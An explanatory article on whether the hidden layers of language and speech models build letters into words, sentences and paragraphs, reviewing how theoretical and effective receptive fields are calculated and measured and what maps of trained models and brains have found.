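# Do hidden layers build letters into words, sentences and paragraphs? The evidence, and the limits of receptive-field maps

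## What the claim says and how it can be divided

Deep learning is a form of machine learning in which data pass through a stack of processing stages, called layers, and training on examples adjusts the numerical settings of every layer. A sequence model is a deep learning system whose input comes in an order that matters, such as the words of a text. The most familiar kind is the language model, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it.

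According to a common account, early layers in such models combine letters into words, later layers combine words into phrases and sentences, and the last layers combine sentences into paragraphs. Each of these stretches of text works as a unit, called a constituent, and its height in the hierarchy is called its level.

The source usually cited for this account is "Deep learning", a review in *Nature* by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015). They wrote that deep networks exploit the property that "many natural signals are compositional hierarchies", in which higher-level features consist of lower-level ones. Their main example is images, in which edges form motifs, motifs form parts, and parts form objects. They cover speech and text together in a single sentence, which lists a similar hierarchy of sounds, phones, phonemes, syllables, words and sentences.

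The common account attributes more than this to LeCun and colleagues. Their list runs from sounds to sentences and includes neither letters nor paragraphs. For images, they also assign features to layers, with edges in the first, motifs in the second and, more tentatively, parts of objects in the third. They make no such assignment for text. The review describes a network that reads an English sentence word by word and ends with a vector representing the whole thought, so it combines the words as it reads them, not from layer to layer. According to Nautilus' *Last Words Computational Linguistics and Deep Learning*, LeCun did speak of "entire sentences and paragraphs" in June 2015, but as the next thing for machines to understand. The idea that each layer holds one level of the hierarchy in text is an extrapolation from vision. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta,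 Petrini and colleagues, 2023) calls the general version, in which representations grow more complex from layer to layer, "a popular idea", and also illustrates it with edges and faces.

### How distant text reaches a position

A layer consists of many units, each of which computes a weighted sum of numbers from the layer below and applies a non-linear function to the result, often one that turns negative values into zero. In a sequence model, a layer produces a list of numbers for every position in the text, called the position's hidden state at that layer. The common account is about how hidden states differ between low and high layers.

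An example text has two short paragraphs. The first reads "The old boat leaked. Nobody had painted it in years." The second reads "Anna bought it anyway." To represent the first "it" properly, a model needs information from "boat", five words back. Three designs move that information to "it" in different ways.

In a convolutional network, each unit takes its input from a small patch of positions in the layer below, and all positions share the same weights. If the patch is three words wide, the first layer's state at "it" depends on "painted", "it" and "in". Each further layer adds one word on each side, so "boat" affects the state at "it" only from the fifth layer up. Many convolutional networks also have pooling layers, which keep, for example, the largest value in a patch, so that a small shift in the input has little effect on the output.

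A recurrent network takes in one word at a time and updates a single running state. Information from "boat" has to survive five updates to affect the state at "it". LeCun and colleagues report that such networks have difficulty learning to store information for very long. One remedy, the long short-term memory network, adds a memory cell that copies its own contents forward until a learned gate clears them.

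Attention removes the intermediate steps. It is the central mechanism of the transformer, the standard design for large language models. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, an earlier draft of the same textbook, reduce it to a weighted sum:

$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the share that position $j$ contributes to the result at position $i$. The shares add up to one. The model recomputes them for each text by comparing the vector at $i$ with the vector at each earlier position, so "boat" can receive a large share and "had" a small one when the model computes the result at "it". In the full version, learned matrices transform the vectors before the comparison and before the sum, and several attention "heads" do this in parallel with different matrices.

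A unit's theoretical receptive field is the set of input positions that the architecture allows to influence it. For a convolutional network, a simple formula gives the size of this field, and convolution forces the early layers to be local. A transformer with unrestricted attention has no such constraint, since its first layer can draw on every earlier word in the text the model has been given. If its early layers still deal mainly with short stretches of text, that pattern comes from training, and only measurement can reveal it.

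In left-to-right models, the sum above is also restricted to earlier positions, so the state at "boat" contains no information about "leaked". A state for the whole first sentence can therefore exist only at its full stop or later.

Transformers also have residual connections, which add a component's input to its output. Each layer therefore adds to the vector it receives instead of replacing it, and the original vector for "boat" remains a term in the sum through every layer. Jurafsky and Martin describe the result as a stream that each component reads from and writes to. They add that the stream represents the current word in the early layers and usually the *following* word in the highest ones, because the model's final task is to predict that word.

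A language model's output fits badly with a simple progression from letters to paragraphs. An image classifier outputs the name of an object, which is the top of the image hierarchy, but a language model outputs a prediction about the next small piece of text. If the model forms a representation of a paragraph at all, that representation must either be strongest below the top layers or share those layers with the prediction of the next word.

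### Tokens and the missing letters

Most language models receive text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, rather than as letters. Software called a tokenizer cuts the text into these tokens. Common words usually stay whole, while rare ones are split into several pieces. In extreme cases, Columbia University's *COMS 4705* explains, they are split into single characters or bytes. Byte-pair encoding, a widely used method, builds the set of tokens before the network's training begins. It starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token.

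Each token has a number, which selects a vector from a table. In Jurafsky and Martin's illustration, "thanks for all the" becomes 5, 4000, 10532, 2224. The number 5 does not encode that "thanks" has six letters or begins with a t. Such a model must learn anything it represents about spelling indirectly, from regularities in its training text.

The tokenizer, then, has already joined the letters of a frequent word like "boat" into one token, based on frequency counts, before the first layer runs. For a rarer word, the layers combine fragments, not letters, into a representation of the whole word, a process researchers call detokenization. How much detokenization is needed depends on the language. Jurafsky and Martin show a tokenizer that leaves most English words nearly intact but cuts the German *Energieinhalt* ("energy content") into three. Taken literally, the claim that layers turn letters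 into words applies only to models that take in characters, or to byte-level models, which read raw bytes (roughly letters, in English) with no tokenizer.

### Six claims in one

The common account combines at least six claims, and an experiment that supports one may be irrelevant to another. The boat text has all the levels: the letters b, o, a and t, the word "boat", the phrase "the old boat", the sentence ending in "leaked", and a two-sentence paragraph.

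*Reach* is the claim that deeper layers respond to longer stretches of text. It concerns a unit's effective receptive field, which is the set of input positions that measurably influence the unit in a trained model and how strongly each one does. The claim would lose support if, over many texts, words as far from "years" as "old" influenced the state at "years" as strongly in layer 2 as in layer 10.

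*Boundary* is the claim that this sensitivity follows the edges of constituents. A unit's integration window is how its sensitivity to an input varies with the input's distance. The window is structure-yoked if it changes at constituent boundaries and position-yoked if it depends only on distance. The claim fails for paragraphs if the state at "Anna" depends on "years", across the paragraph break, as much as states within a paragraph usually depend on the preceding word.

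Even a clear drop in attention at a paragraph break needs a control, as Xiang (2026) found in *Paragraph Boundaries Are Not White Space*. The order of the words does not determine the paragraphs, since a text of $n$ tokens can be divided in $2^{n-1}$ ways. Xiang therefore trained small eight-layer transformers that received each token's paragraph number as a separate coordinate. Altering that number while leaving every token in place changed the attention between paragraphs. But attention also dropped at boundaries in a matching model whose paragraph labels were random. The depth of the drop distinguished real paragraphs from random ones, but the difference was clear in only two of the three collections of text.

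*Identity* is the claim that the hidden state specifies which constituent the model has just processed, such as "boat" rather than "coat", or a noun phrase serving as subject rather than object. Indistinguishable states after "the old boat" and after other kinds of phrases would count against this claim. Researchers usually test it with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's hidden states. Jin (2026) classes linear-probe results as associational evidence, which can show that a state carries the information but not that the model relies on it.

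A state could pass that test by recording the exact words. *Invariance* is the stronger claim that the state does not depend on which words make up the constituent. LeCun and colleagues describe the same requirement in vision, where a classifier has to distinguish a white wolf from a white Samoyed dog whatever the animal's pose. Cagnetta and colleagues made invariance measurable with artificial data from a context-free grammar. The grammar's rules rewrite each symbol as a sequence of lower symbols, so every string has a tree. Several lower sequences can stand for the same higher symbol, and a network has the invariance if swapping one for another barely changes its internal state. In the boat text, such a swap might replace "the old boat" with "that rusty ferry", which is still a noun phrase and still the subject. If this changed the state as much as substituting a different kind of constituent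 does, that would count against invariance.

Residual connections complicate the test in a transformer because they keep the vector for "boat" or "ferry" in the sum. The state as a whole is therefore unlikely to be invariant, though some part of it may be. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) gives a theoretical account of how invariance could arise from local correlations in the training data. However, the account is for a supervised task and is based on an analysis of a proposed learning algorithm, not of the gradient descent used to train real networks.

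*Use* is the claim that later computation depends on the state. Researchers can test this with activation patching, which means copying a hidden state from one run of a model into another and checking what changes. For example, they could take the state at "boats" from a run on "The old boats leaked", insert it at "boat" in the original run, and check whether the prediction after "Nobody had painted" shifts from "it" towards "them". If the prediction did not shift, that would be evidence against use, at least for that state and that prediction, although the model might also hold the same information somewhere the patch did not change.

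*Order* is the claim that the levels appear in sequence across layers, with words below phrases and phrases below sentences. It would count against this claim if the first sentence of the boat text were identifiable in the same layer as "boat" or a lower one. The order across layers is different from the order in which a model learns the levels during training. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes a 12-layer language model trained from scratch on web text. After about a billion tokens, it put words together correctly over short spans but did not yet produce coherent sentences. With more training, the coherent spans grew longer. This model therefore learned words before sentences, but it could still have ended up with both in the same layers.

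### How the claims come apart

A unit's value could be the plain average of the vectors of all the words so far. Its window would cover the whole text, but its value would be the same after "the boat sank the ship" as after "the ship sank the boat". If the average restarted at every full stop, the window would follow sentence boundaries exactly, but the two sentences would still produce the same value.

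Identity and invariance can also occur separately. A unit that is active only after the exact string "the old boat" identifies that phrase perfectly, but it becomes inactive when any word is replaced with a synonym. A unit with a constant value is unaffected by synonyms because it doesn't distinguish any phrase from another. LeCun and colleagues therefore ask for selectivity and invariance together. Low sensitivity to synonyms means little until another measurement shows that the state distinguishes constituents that really differ.

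Use does not follow from any of these claims. Even if a probe can read "subject" from the state at "boat" with perfect accuracy, whichever noun phrase is there, the later layers may not use that part of the state and may instead recompute the subject from the individual words. Order can be false even if all the other claims are true, because attention lets a single layer draw on both near and distant text, and different heads in that layer could handle different levels.

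Identity and reach are not fully independent. A state cannot identify a sentence whose words have no influence on it, so identity requires some reach. If a measurement finds that the start of a sentence has no influence on a state, then the state does not depend on the whole sentence. But a state influenced by every word in the sentence may still be no more than the average.

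## How a receptive field is calculated and measured

Receptive fields show how much of the input reaches a unit. The theoretical field is calculated from the architecture, while the effective field is measured by experiment on the trained model. Published work often confuses the two terms. Le and Borji (2017), in *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons*, use "effective" for the whole area that could influence a unit, which is the theoretical field. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026) uses it for a figure that depends only on attention window size and the number of layers.

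### Counting positions in a convolutional network

A convolutional layer has a filter width $k$, the number of positions each unit takes in, and a stride $s$, the number of positions the filter moves from one unit to the next. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, count backwards from one unit at the top. Suppose $r_l$ neighbouring positions in layer $l$ affect that unit. Their filters start $s_l$ positions apart in the layer below, and the last one extends over $k_l$ positions, so together they cover

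$$r_{l-1} = s_l\,(r_l - 1) + k_l$$

positions there. Starting from a single unit and repeating this down to the text gives

$$r_0 = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1) \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

Each layer widens the receptive field by its filter width minus one, multiplied by the strides of all the layers beneath it. The strides matter because one step in a high layer corresponds to many steps in the text.

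Some networks use dilated filters, which skip positions. With dilation $d$, the filter's neighbouring inputs lie $d$ positions apart, so the filter spans $d(k-1)+1$ positions. This span replaces $k$ in the formula. Three four-layer networks compare as follows.

| Design | Added by layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width 3, stride 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Width 2, stride 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
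| Width 2, stride 1, dilations 1, 2, 4, 8 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

The gap widens quickly with depth. The first design needs 500 layers to cover 1,000 letters, while the other two need ten if the doubling continues.

A field of 16 letters need not correspond to any constituent. With stride 2, the network divides the text into fixed blocks, which match words only by coincidence. In "The old boat leaked.", the first three units of the second layer cover "The", "old" and "boat" (the first two with the space that follows), but the next two cover " lea" and "ked.". Although the first three look like word detectors, adding one letter at the start of the text would misalign them with the words. The dilated network keeps a unit at every position, each with its own 16-letter field, and the placement of these fields doesn't depend on word boundaries either.

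When a network has several routes from input to output, as it does with residual connections, its receptive field is the largest of the routes' fields, provided the routes are aligned. Araujo and colleagues calculated a field 1,507 pixels wide for a 152-layer image network. They note that in recent networks the field usually covers the entire image, at which point knowing its size no longer helps much in understanding what the network does.

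### Attention with and without a window

A transformer with full attention reaches that point in its first layer, so the calculation cannot distinguish layer 2 from layer 10.

Sliding-window attention restores a limit because each position attends only to the latest $W$ positions, including itself. DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, show that each layer extends the reach by $W-1$ positions, so after $L$ layers a state can depend on text $L(W-1)$ positions back. This is the convolutional formula with stride 1 and window size in place of filter size. Most authors round the distance to window size times depth, which gives 6,144 tokens for twelve layers and a 512-token window, instead of the exact 6,132.

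Some models combine windowed and full attention. Meta's Muse Glimmer repeats a pattern of three layers with a 2,048-token window followed by one with full attention. Its theoretical receptive field grows to 6,142 tokens by the third layer and covers the whole context at the fourth.

Information from beyond one window has to travel in several hops, each in a different layer. *Block-Recurrent Transformers* (Hutchins, Schlag and colleagues, 2022) points out that this is harder for a model to learn than attending to a word directly. The paper also gives the extreme case of a theoretical field larger than the practical one: a long short-term memory network has an infinite theoretical field, but has difficulty passing information across more than a few hundred tokens.

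### The profile of influence inside the field

In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) analysed how influence varies within a receptive field. They measure an input value's influence by the partial derivative $\partial y/\partial x$, the rate at which a unit's value $y$ changes as the input value $x$ changes very slightly. Because this rate usually depends on the whole input, they average it over many inputs.

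In the simplest case, where every weight equals one and the network has no non-linear functions, the derivative equals the number of routes from the input to the unit. In the first network in the table, the nine positions have 1, 4, 10, 16, 19, 16, 10, 4 and 1 routes. The middle five positions account for 71 of the 81 routes.

A route through the network resembles a random walk with one step per layer, and the sum of many independent steps approaches a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution. For $n$ layers of width $k$ with equal weights, its standard deviation is

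$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n\,(k^2-1)}{12}}$$

For width 3, this gives 1.6 positions in a field of 9 after four layers, and 8.2 positions in a field of 201 after a hundred. The theoretical field grows in proportion to $n$ and the effective field in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, so the effective field's share of the theoretical one shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

The derivation assumes that all layers share the same filter weights, or at least weights whose variance differs only by a constant factor. The strict result also requires positive weights. For random weights with mean zero, the Gaussian describes the variance of the derivative, not the derivative itself. With non-linear functions, Luo and colleagues must also assume that the derivatives are independent of the weights, which they acknowledge is generally untrue. The result holds in the limit of many layers, so the influence of any single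 position can deviate from the curve.

The layers of the dilated network in the table differ from one another. Exactly one route leads from each of the network's 16 positions to the top, so the profile is flat when the weights are equal. Luo and colleagues saw a similar result when they put dilated layers into a 15-layer network. The effective field grew and became rectangular.

In their experiments with untrained networks, the effective field grew as $n$ to the power 0.56, close to the predicted 0.5. In a network that labels street scenes, with a theoretical field 505 pixels across, training widened the effective field from about 100 pixels to nearly 150. The Gaussian is therefore best taken as a description of the network before training. The effective field grows with depth even before the network has learned anything.

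The proof does not carry over to transformers, because attention recomputes its weights for every text. MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* makes a related argument that the effective field of sliding-window attention stays on the order of one window at any depth, because attention dilutes information over the window and residual connections favour the current position. If attention supplied 5% of each new state, information that needed two hops would arrive along any one route with a weight of at most 0.25%. But depth adds routes, since two hops can take place in any of 66 pairs of layers in a twelve-layer model. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) concludes more cautiously that the effective field grows with depth, but less than proportionally.

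### Accumulating gradients

Chi, Rudnicky and colleagues (2022), in *Dissecting Transformer Length Extrapolation via The Lens of Receptive Field Analysis*, adapted the derivative method to language models. The gradient $g_m$ collects the derivatives of the model's prediction with respect to every number in the vector of input token $m$. They turn its length into a share of the total:

$$s_m = \frac{\lVert g_m \rVert}{\sum_n \lVert g_n \rVert}$$

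They then add up the shares from the most recent token backwards. The effective field is the number of tokens needed to pass 99%.

They applied this to twelve-layer transformers trained on 512-token texts. With a window of 100 tokens, the theoretical field (window times depth) is about 1,200 tokens, but the measured field was under 512. Windows of 120, 160 and 320 tokens gave measured fields of 768, 1,024 and 1,536 tokens, which are between 40% and 53% of the theoretical field, or about five or six windows of text instead of twelve. Because all the models had twelve layers, these figures do not show how the field depends on depth.

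The measured field also predicted whether a model could handle texts longer than those it was trained on. Models whose measured field fitted within the training length handled longer texts as well as short ones. The model with the 160-token window failed on longer texts. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 6.4 to 67 when the text grew from 512 to 1,024 tokens. After Chi and colleagues trained it on texts of 1,024 tokens, which matched the size of its measured field, its perplexity stayed at 6.2 even on texts of 8,192 tokens.

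The method needs only one forward and one backward pass per prediction, but it requires access to the model's weights. The numbers above are for the final prediction. To map a hidden layer, a researcher has to start the backward pass from that layer, once for each unit or for some summary of the units.

A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to a token's vector, smaller than any change made by swapping one word for another. A unit that currently outputs zero can have a gradient of zero everywhere, even if a different word would activate it. Luo and colleagues ran into this problem, so they averaged over many runs. The 99% cut-off can also stretch the field over tokens that matter little. If a thousand distant tokens each hold 0.002% of the total, or 2% together, the field has to extend across about 500 of them to pass 99%. The same cut-off can exclude a single distant name with a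 share of 0.9%, even if the prediction depends on that name.

A large gradient also need not reflect the content of the text. In one model trained on 512-token texts, Chi and colleagues found a sudden jump at token 512 when the model was predicting token 2,048. When they trained on 128-token texts, the jump moved to token 128. They attribute it to overfitting of the signals that mark each token's position.

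The gradient method can be checked on a task where the required field is known. Whether a string of bits contains an even number of ones depends on every bit, so a model that solves this task must have a field that covers the whole string. *Transformer Working Memory Enables Regular Language Reasoning And Natural Language Length Extrapolation* (Chi, Rudnicky and colleagues, 2023) presents a transformer that solves this and similar tasks. The gradient method gave a field covering the whole input for that model, but only a local window for the same design trained on ordinary text. The size of a field therefore depends on the training task as well as the architecture.

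### Truncating the context

A second method deletes the distant text and compares the results. Cífka and Liutkus (2022), in *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*, let a model predict the same token from the last $c$ tokens only, for every $c$ up to 1,023. They compare each prediction with the one from the longest context:

$$D_c = \sum_w p_{\text{full}}(w)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{full}}(w)}{p_c(w)}$$

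The sum runs over all possible next tokens $w$ and is zero if the shorter context gives the same prediction. A context token's score is how much $D_c$ falls when the context grows just enough to include that token.

In three language models of up to 6.1 billion parameters, most of the improvement in prediction came from contexts of 8 to 256 tokens. For the largest model, the error on most parts of speech levelled off at 16 to 64 tokens, but proper nouns kept getting easier to predict as the context grew. An average over all tokens would hide this difference, which is a reason to report reach separately for different kinds of words.

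The method needs no access to the model's weights, but a document of $N$ tokens takes $N$ runs. A high score means that a token adds something to the text after it, not that the token is important on its own. In the boat text, the second sentence may already make "it" likely after "Anna bought". "Boat" would then score close to zero, even if the model uses it whenever the full text is available.

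Truncation also makes a text begin abruptly. Cífka and Liutkus consider this harmless for the usual language models, whose training texts also start at arbitrary points. The abrupt start may matter more for hidden states. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind cut prompts down to their last few tokens and, at each layer, compared the final token's hidden state with its state in the full prompt. They subtracted the average state and then measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. This method needs only one extra short run per text and length to cover every layer.

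With five tokens left, the similarity was high in the early layers, fell gradually until about layer 10, then levelled off and rose slightly in the last layer. To test whether the early similarity came from the current token alone, the team also removed everything except that token and a start marker. Similarity was then much lower, even after the first layer, so the early layers draw on nearby tokens too. But with five tokens it never reached 1, so they also use some distant text. The team calls this pattern a soft specialisation.

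The states for punctuation and common words changed more than those for word fragments. The team suspects that this is partly a side effect of truncation. Models sometimes direct spare attention to an early full stop or line break, and truncation can move an ordinary full stop close enough to the start to be used this way. In that case, the change in its state reflects its new position rather than the loss of distant words. Edits that keep the length of the text, such as swapping or scrambling words, avoid this problem but have others.

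### Attributing a prediction through a layer

Attribution divides the credit for one prediction among the connections in a layer. *Self-Attention Attribution* (2020) does this for attention by scaling a layer's attention weights from zero up to their actual values and accumulating the gradient along the way:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = \alpha_{ij} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(t\alpha)}{\partial \alpha_{ij}}\, dt$$

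Here $F$ is the model's output for the chosen answer, $\alpha$ stands for all the attention weights in the layer, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$. In practice, a sum over steps replaces the integral, and each step requires a forward and a backward pass. The distances between pairs with strong scores then give a receptive field for each layer.

The distances increased steadily with depth on SST-2, which involves classifying a single sentence as positive or negative. But on MNLI, which involves judging whether one sentence follows from another, they were short in the first two layers, short again in layers 6 to 8, and long in the top three.

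These scores measure effects on one particular answer, so a layer might combine words across a whole sentence and still score zero if the combination does not affect that answer. The distances are between positions *within* the layer. A state two positions away may already contain information from twenty words back, so a short distance in layer 8 does not mean that layer 8 depends only on nearby text.

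### Why attention weights are not a receptive field

Attention weights are easier to obtain than any of these measurements because the model already computes them, so some researchers use them as the effective field. *DeciMamba* (2024) describes a measure based on mean attention distance, and *Exploring Transformer Extrapolation* (2023) defines the field as the smallest window that contains most of the information in the attention. However, a position's contribution depends on more than its attention weight.

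The model multiplies each attention weight by a value vector, the transformed state at that position, so a larger weight can contribute less than a smaller one. A weight of 0.6 on a value vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.06, while a weight of 0.1 on one of length 3 contributes 0.3. Language models also give the first few tokens of a text very high weights even when those tokens are irrelevant, a phenomenon called attention sinks. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* explains sinks as a place to put attention that the model doesn't need elsewhere. Performance collapses without them, but a high weight on the first word is still poor evidence that the model is using the word's meaning.

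Residual connections bypass the weights altogether, so the current position's previous state carries over in full, however little attention that position gives itself.

The largest problem for a map of distances is that attention above the first layer acts on states that already mix information from several words. DeLise and Cromelin demonstrated this by giving models a secret code followed by filler text. The models kept the stored states of only the latest 512 tokens. By the time they had to name the code, its own states were gone and could receive no attention weight. However, the remaining states had been computed while the code, or states carrying information about it, were still available.

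When the code was just out of reach, Mistral 7B still picked it from four candidates in 97% of trials, and Muse Glimmer did so in 100%. When the models recomputed everything from only the last 512 tokens, average accuracy was at chance, about 25%, as soon as the code was outside those tokens. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, scored only 32% with its stored states, although its architecture allows the same kind of relay.

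## What receptive-field maps of trained models have found

Several maps of trained networks use experimental designs from brain research on how far back in time a region's response depends on what a person has heard. In *Topographic Mapping of a Hierarchy of Temporal Receptive Windows* (2011), Lerner, Honey and colleagues call this length of time a temporal receptive window. It is the brain's counterpart to an effective receptive field.

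### A story in pieces

Lerner and colleagues cut a recording of a seven-minute story into 608 words, 69 sentences or 11 paragraphs, then shuffled the pieces. A word lasted 0.7 seconds on average, a sentence 7.7 seconds and a paragraph 38 seconds. Eleven people listened to each version in a brain scanner. They also used recordings of the intact story and of the story played backwards.

For every small region of the brain, the researchers correlated each listener's response over time with the average response of the other listeners. If a region responds only to the current sound, the listeners' responses should match in every version. If it has to accumulate a whole sentence, they should match only when the sentences are intact, because shuffled words don't form anything coherent to accumulate.

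In the early auditory cortex, the responses matched in every version, even the backward one. In areas next to it, they matched only when words or sentences were intact, and in areas further away, only when paragraphs were intact. The medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, responded reliably only to the complete story.

Lerner and colleagues also rearranged the recorded responses to the shuffled sentences into the original story order. In an area with a sentence-length window, the rearranged response resembled the response to the intact story, so the preceding sentence made little difference there. Because the scanner's signal is slow, this analysis covered only sentences longer than six seconds, about half of them.

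The result resembles the common account of deep learning, with words at the bottom and paragraphs at the top, but the transitions were gradual, and Lerner and colleagues warn that they did not design the study to find a "words area" or a "sentences area". The study also cannot distinguish the effect of a linguistic unit from the effect of its duration. Shuffling sentences destroys all order beyond about eight seconds, so a region that accumulates eight seconds of any speech would give much the same result as one that accumulates a sentence. Lerner and colleagues expected windows to depend on the amount of information rather than on elapsed time, since slow speech is still easy to understand, but they did not test this.

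### Replacing the earlier text

Honey, one of the researchers on the brain study, later co-wrote *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models* (Chien, Zhang and Honey, 2020), which applied a related design to two long short-term memory networks. One reads words and has two hidden layers, and the other reads single characters and has three.

They chose 77 long sentences from an English translation of *Anna Karenina*, split each one at a comma followed by "and", and replaced the first part with passages from elsewhere in the novel. The second part stayed the same, so any difference between the model's states in the two versions as it reads that part must come from the earlier text. The time this difference takes to fade shows how long the model retains that text.

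In both models, the difference faded more slowly in the higher layers, which supports the claim that higher layers have a longer reach. But few units retained the earlier text for long. Chien and colleagues define a unit's timescale as the number of words or characters it takes for the difference to halve. In the top layer of the word model, about 70% of units had a timescale of less than three words, and only about 13% had one of more than seven. The character model is the more direct test of the claim that layers turn letters into words. In its top layer, over 63% of units had a timescale of less than three characters, and fewer than 15% had one of more than ten. The slowest unit had a timescale of 50 characters. A top layer can therefore have a longer reach than the layers below it even though most of its units respond mainly to the last few letters.

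Some of the slower units have a known function. Earlier work on the word model had identified a "syntax unit" whose activity follows the depth of the sentence's syntax tree, and Chien and colleagues measured its timescale at about seven words. They also disabled two groups of long-timescale units, and disabling each group affected the model's predictions at different positions in the sentence. This is evidence that the model uses those units, but not that they represent particular constituents.

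The experiment also produced an early sign of a boundary effect. Most units showed little dependence on the replaced text when it ended in a full stop instead of a comma. But a model can learn to clear its memory at a full stop without recognising sentences in any other way. Testing whether it recognises them by other means requires text without punctuation.

### Clock time or speech structure

Changing the speed of speech separates duration from structure, because a slowed-down word takes longer but is still one word. *Understanding Adaptive, Multiscale Temporal Integration In Deep Speech Recognition Systems* (Keshishian, Norman-Haignere and Mesgarani, 2021) applied this method to DeepSpeech2, a network that turns audio into letters through two convolutional layers and five recurrent ones.

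To measure a unit's integration window, the researchers placed the same clip of speech between two different sets of neighbouring clips. If the clip is longer than the window, at some moment the window contains only the clip, and the unit then responds the same way in both settings. They tried clips from 20 milliseconds to 2.48 seconds long and took the window to be the shortest clip length at which the two responses reached a correlation of 0.75.

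In the trained network, the median window increased from 58 milliseconds in the first convolutional layer to 592 milliseconds in the last recurrent layer. Before training, the recurrent layers had similar windows, with medians between 167 and 204 milliseconds. Training shortened the windows of the early layers and lengthened those of the later ones, so the hierarchy of lengths in this network was largely learned.

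The researchers then slowed the speech down or sped it up by 20% and calculated an adaptation index:

$$\text{adaptation} = \frac{I_{\text{mod}}/I_{\text{ref}} - 1}{D_{\text{mod}}/D_{\text{ref}} - 1}$$

Here $I$ is the length of the integration window, $D$ is the duration of the speech, "mod" means the modified recording and "ref" means the natural one. If the speech becomes 20% longer, the index is 1 when a 500-millisecond window grows to 600 milliseconds, and 0.1 when it grows to only 510 milliseconds.

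The median index rose from 0.19 in the first recurrent layer to 0.84 in the third for slowed speech, and from 0.21 to 0.63 for faster speech. An untrained network had values near zero throughout. A purely convolutional network also adapted more in its later layers, though less than the recurrent networks.

Keshishian and colleagues call the adaptive windows structure-yoked, but their test does not show that a window begins or ends at a word boundary. Uniform stretching lengthens every speech sound, syllable and word by the same proportion, so the index cannot show which of them a window follows, or whether it follows any of them exactly.

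The human auditory cortex behaved differently from the network. In *Temporal integration in human auditory cortex is predominantly yoked to absolute time*, Norman-Haignere, Keshishian and colleagues (2024) recorded from electrodes inside the brains of neurosurgical patients, using slowed speech that lasted three times as long as the compressed speech. The windows lengthened only about 5% as much as the speech did, even in areas that specialise in speech. The same procedure detected a clear shift in DeepSpeech2, so the small effect in the brain is unlikely to be due to an insensitive method.

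*Neurons in auditory cortex integrate information* reports that windows in ferrets also stay fixed in absolute time when sounds are stretched or compressed by a factor of two. Neither result shows what happens at the scale of sentences. The human study covered only windows shorter than a second within the auditory cortex, and the regions that needed intact paragraphs in Lerner's study lie beyond it. Windows still lengthen from one stage of the auditory cortex to the next, so a hierarchy of lengths can exist without each stage following a larger unit of speech.

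### How influence fades with distance in language models

Skrill and Norman-Haignere (2023), in *Large language models transition from integrating across position-yoked, exponential windows*, asked whether a window depends only on the number of words or also changes at the end of a sentence. Their question applies a version of the distinction between time and structure to text, although Keshishian and colleagues thought the distinction had no meaning for language models because their input already consists of words.

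Most of their results come from the smallest version of GPT-2, a 12-layer transformer that OpenAI released in 2019. They repeated the main tests on Meta's first LLaMA model and on RoBERTa, which learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. All three models are several generations old, so what the findings show about these particular models is now mainly of historical interest.

Their method replaces one word and records how much each unit changes at that word and at every later one. For one unit, the integration window is

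$$\theta[\Delta] = \frac{1}{IK}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|\,a_i[k+\Delta] - a_i^{k*}[k+\Delta]\,\right|$$

Here $a_i[j]$ is the unit's value at position $j$ of text $i$, and $a_i^{k*}[j]$ is its value at the same position after swapping word $k$. $\Delta$ is the distance from the swapped word, and the average is over $I$ texts and $K$ swaps. Dividing by $\theta[0]$ makes every curve equal 1 at the swapped word.

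The texts were 600-word passages of American English without punctuation or capital letters. For each replacement, Skrill and Norman-Haignere picked one of five words that another language model rated likely in that position.

After trying seven types of curve, they found that a mixture of two fitted best in every layer:

$$\frac{\theta[\Delta]}{\theta[0]} \approx c\,(\Delta+1)^{-a} + (1-c)\,e^{-b\Delta}$$

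The first part is a power law, which falls quickly at first but has a long tail. The second part is an exponential, which loses the same fraction of its value with each word. The number $c$ is the weight of the power law, and $a$ and $b$ set how fast the two parts fall. The median values reported for GPT-2 give these curves, before weighting by $c$.

| Part of the curve | Rate | After 1 word | After 10 words | After 100 words |
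|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, layer 2 | $b$ = 4.386 | 1.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Exponential, layer 6 | $b$ = 0.697 | 50% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Power law, layer 3 | $a$ = 1.022 | 49% | 8.6% | 0.9% |
| Power law, layer 12 | $a$ = 0.512 | 70% | 29% | 9.4% |

Both parts of the curve therefore reached further in deeper layers. The median weight of the power law also rose, from 0.108 in layer 1 to 0.274 in layer 11, though the exponential still had about three-quarters of the weight in the late layers. But the weight describes only the height of the curve at the swapped word. Because the power law has a long tail, it accounted for about 20 times as much of the total influence as the exponential did in the final layer.

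In LLaMA, windows also lengthened with depth, mostly because the weight on the power law increased; the two rates changed little. RoBERTa had similar windows, but they extended in both directions.

An untrained GPT-2 had flat windows in every layer, so a word 100 positions back had as much influence as the previous one. The only exception was a peak at the swapped word itself, which probably comes from the residual connections. The trained model's preference for nearby words in early layers therefore came from training, not from the architecture. Training narrowed this model's windows, most of all in the lowest layers.

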